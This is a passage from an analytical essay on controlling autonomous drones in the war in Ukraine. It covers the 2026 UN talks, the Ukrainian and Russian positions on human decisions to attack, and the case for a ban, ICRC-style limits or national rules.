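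The difficulty of inspecting drone software suggests that strict control is hard, but it is little evidence that governments have left it too late, because nobody could have inspected the software reliably in 2016 either. Many rules of war also work without inspections. For example, no inspector can check in advance that soldiers will spare prisoners, but investigators can establish violations afterwards from witnesses, orders and physical evidence.

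Autonomous drones leave some evidence of this kind, as the Molniya wrecks did. Governments could make such investigations easier by requiring armies to store each drone's orders and software version before launch. An army could forge or withhold those records, especially during a war, but its commanders would know that a court might ask for them later.

### The expert group's text

The UN expert group finished three years of work early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) acknowledges that the group's final text retains some substance. Governments agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, on the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law, and on restrictions for weapons that cannot comply. But after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, the group dropped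 references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons.

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the last day, The Washington Post reported. According to Prokerala's summary of the report, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), they removed a provision requiring humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The Post cited documents and three people familiar with the talks. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to its requests for comment.

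Delegates' public statements the following week support much of this account. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a United Nations transcript. Brazil said that all earlier versions had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, and that the final text fell short of recognising an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Neither country mentioned the human review of targets. Panama came closest, regretting the loss of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. The evidence for the deletion that matters most for this war therefore comes mainly from the Post's sources.

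The American delegate called the same text a success, praised its paragraphs on control and human judgment, and said the group had needed more time for other issues. Before the group adopted the report, Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, put on record its view that the text creates no new legal obligations and that "control and human judgment" do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

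Most governments want more than this, as votes in the UN General Assembly show. On 1 December 2025, they supported the Geneva work "with a view to future negotiations" in the Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots (2025) still called the text extremely disappointing because it did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations urgently. In the committee's 2026 vote, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions put pressure on governments but do not bind them.

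### The November conference

Decisions in Geneva require consensus, so a majority is not enough. The convention's review conference began on 16 November 2026 with Russia refusing to accept the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the rest of the week. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, marking them as disputed. Overnight from Friday to Saturday, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

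States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. They will do so in 2027 and 2028 and decide only at the end whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Any of the convention's 128 members will still be able to block a binding rule at that point. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the draft, and both were removed overnight. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward".

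Support for a treaty had nevertheless grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states called for negotiations, and a year later Human Rights Watch put the number at 76. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put it at 98, but according to Jurist that count includes states that were only open to the idea.

These states could negotiate elsewhere, as the opponents of mines did. In 1996 the members of the same convention agreed only on modest new rules for mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they completed the Ottawa Convention in about a year. Løvold thinks states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to take a similar route.

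Singapore's delegate gave the main objection in September, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and using such weapons. The objection is especially strong in this war because, if Russia stayed out, the treaty could bind only Ukraine, which would have little reason to join alone. The Ottawa Convention reduced the trade in mines even among states that never joined it, but Russia has still laid mines across Ukraine.

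### Who makes the final decision in Ukraine and Russia

Ukrainian officials say their rule is that a human makes the final decision to attack. Danylo Tsvok's human-in-the-loop approach is one example. The drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy has complained about restrictions on autonomous targeting, which confirms that some exist. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes Ukraine's battlefield robots as "firmly under human control".

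These are all press statements, and none quotes a law or a military order, so it is unclear whether the rule covers every attack or what happens to a unit that breaks it. The rule also seems to have exceptions, including the Octopus interceptor and the tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets. If Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters really hunted Russian soldiers in 2024, the rule did not yet apply, somebody made an exception, or the unit ignored it.

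Ukraine has avoided firm commitments abroad. It was one of 15 states that abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which Russia voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In 2026 Ukraine signed a declaration on the responsible use of military AI at an international summit. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The declaration sets out shared principles and would not stop Ukraine from changing its rule.

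Jamming and the shortage of soldiers are strong reasons to relax the rule. Another is that Russia's Molniya drones do not wait for approval, and a Ukrainian commander could reasonably ask why his drones must. Newswav describes a general fear among governments that a less conscientious enemy could exploit any limits they accept. Ukraine's reasons for keeping the rule include allied support, the risk of friendly fire and the civilians who still live near the front.

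Ukraine might relax the rule for objects before it does for people. Drones could first choose among radar stations, then among trucks. Since trucks have drivers, software would then be choosing attacks that kill people, even if the official rule still protected people from autonomous targeting.

Russia's diplomatic position is better documented, because its delegates have said publicly at the UN that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In September the Russian delegate added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, but he did not explain who has to make the final decision in a Russian unit. Under Russia's position, a crew that programs a drone's route and loads a target class has arguably already exercised control. Russia could therefore use such drones routinely without changing its position, whereas Ukraine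 would have to relax its stated rule.

Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation claimed in November to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. That fits Knutov's pessimism about controls, but Russia's official argument differs from his. Russian diplomats maintain that existing law already governs autonomous weapons well enough. If they are right, some control already exists, so it cannot be too late for it.

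### A ban, limits or national rules

A complete ban would require a human to choose every target. Its great advantage is simplicity. Soldiers could understand the rule, and proof that a weapon had chosen its own target would be enough to prove a violation, whether or not the choice was reasonable. There is also a moral case for a ban, however accurate the software becomes. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office said in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) that "some decisions must forever remain with the human being," meaning above all the decision to take a life. But a complete ban would also forbid interceptors that choose which attack drone to hit, which a country under nightly drone attack would hardly accept.

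Many supporters of a treaty therefore want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only within limits on area and duration and where no civilians are present. Commanders could follow most of these limits by giving different orders, without better software.

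The table applies the proposals to attacks like those in this war. The existing laws of war would continue to apply in every case.

| Attack | Complete ban | ICRC proposal | National rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot marks a tank and the drone follows it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An interceptor chooses which attack drone to hit | Forbidden | Allowed within limits | Each government decides |
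| Software chooses a propane tank at a city gas station | Forbidden | Forbidden | Each government decides |
| Quadcopters attack any soldier or truck they recognise in one section of the front | Forbidden | Forbidden against soldiers; possible against military trucks if no civilians are near | Each government decides |

The ICRC proposal would forbid the Zaporizhzhia attack, however good the software was, because a gas station is not military by nature and civilians were there. Supply vehicles are harder to deal with. An army truck is a military object, but a civilian van carrying ammunition becomes a target only because of how soldiers use it, and a drone's camera cannot show what is inside. A strict version of the proposal would rule out much of what an army might want an autonomous drone to do over a supply road, so Ukraine and Russia would probably both resist it.

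Advocates of national rules argue that the laws of war already cover every weapon. They also argue that a treaty would mostly restrain states that are already careful, and could freeze rules for a technology that changes every few months. The United States made a related argument when it voted against a 2025 UN resolution on military AI, with its delegation warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) goes further and opposes AI arms control in general, arguing that AI can greatly amplify a state's power.

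National rules can be detailed and quick to adopt, as the Pentagon's directive shows, but a government can loosen them just as quickly. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and that by late September nobody outside the government had seen the new version. The current directive contains several provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva, including some on human judgement.

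The last view is that weapons able to recognise targets may spare civilians. Its supporters can compare such weapons with what they would replace. A mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, an artillery shell cannot turn away from a bus, and a human pilot may be exhausted or cruel. In 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson. Software trained to attack only tanks would not have targeted those people.

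But a commander who wanted to attack civilians could choose different target classes for the same software. Even if commanders try to spare civilians, the share of targets that are civilian depends heavily on where they use the weapon. Suppose the software correctly recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for them. On a road with 100 military trucks and 900 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 95 of the trucks and 45 of the civilian vehicles, so about a third of its targets would be civilian. With 900 military trucks and 100 civilian vehicles, the civilian share would be about 0.6 percent. Software accurate enough to spare civilians on a battlefield that most of them have left could therefore still endanger them in a city, which is a good argument for limiting where such weapons are used.

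### Preventing first use and limiting later use

It is too late to prevent the first use of autonomous weapons. If radar-hunting munitions and naval guns count, that first use came long before this war. It is very probably too late for the newer kind that recognises targets by camera, too. Campaigners who hoped to ban autonomous weapons before they were used, as happened with blinding lasers, have lost that chance.

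Governments restricted the use of gas and mines after armies had used both on a huge scale, and the limits reduced the killing even though some states broke them or withdrew. Autonomous weapons are still much less common in this war than gas shells were in 1918, so governments have more time than Knutov suggests. But a working drone design can spread through an army in months, which leaves them less time than the diplomatic calendar implies.

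A treaty will probably come too late for the current fighting. If states agree on a binding protocol at the end of 2028, it will still need ratification. The blinding laser protocol took almost three years after adoption to enter into force, and the Ottawa Convention took about a year and a half. At those speeds, new rules would take effect between mid-2030 and late 2031, and only for the states that joined. Until then, any strict limits on autonomous weapons in Ukraine will have to come from the two armies or from a ceasefire agreement between their governments.
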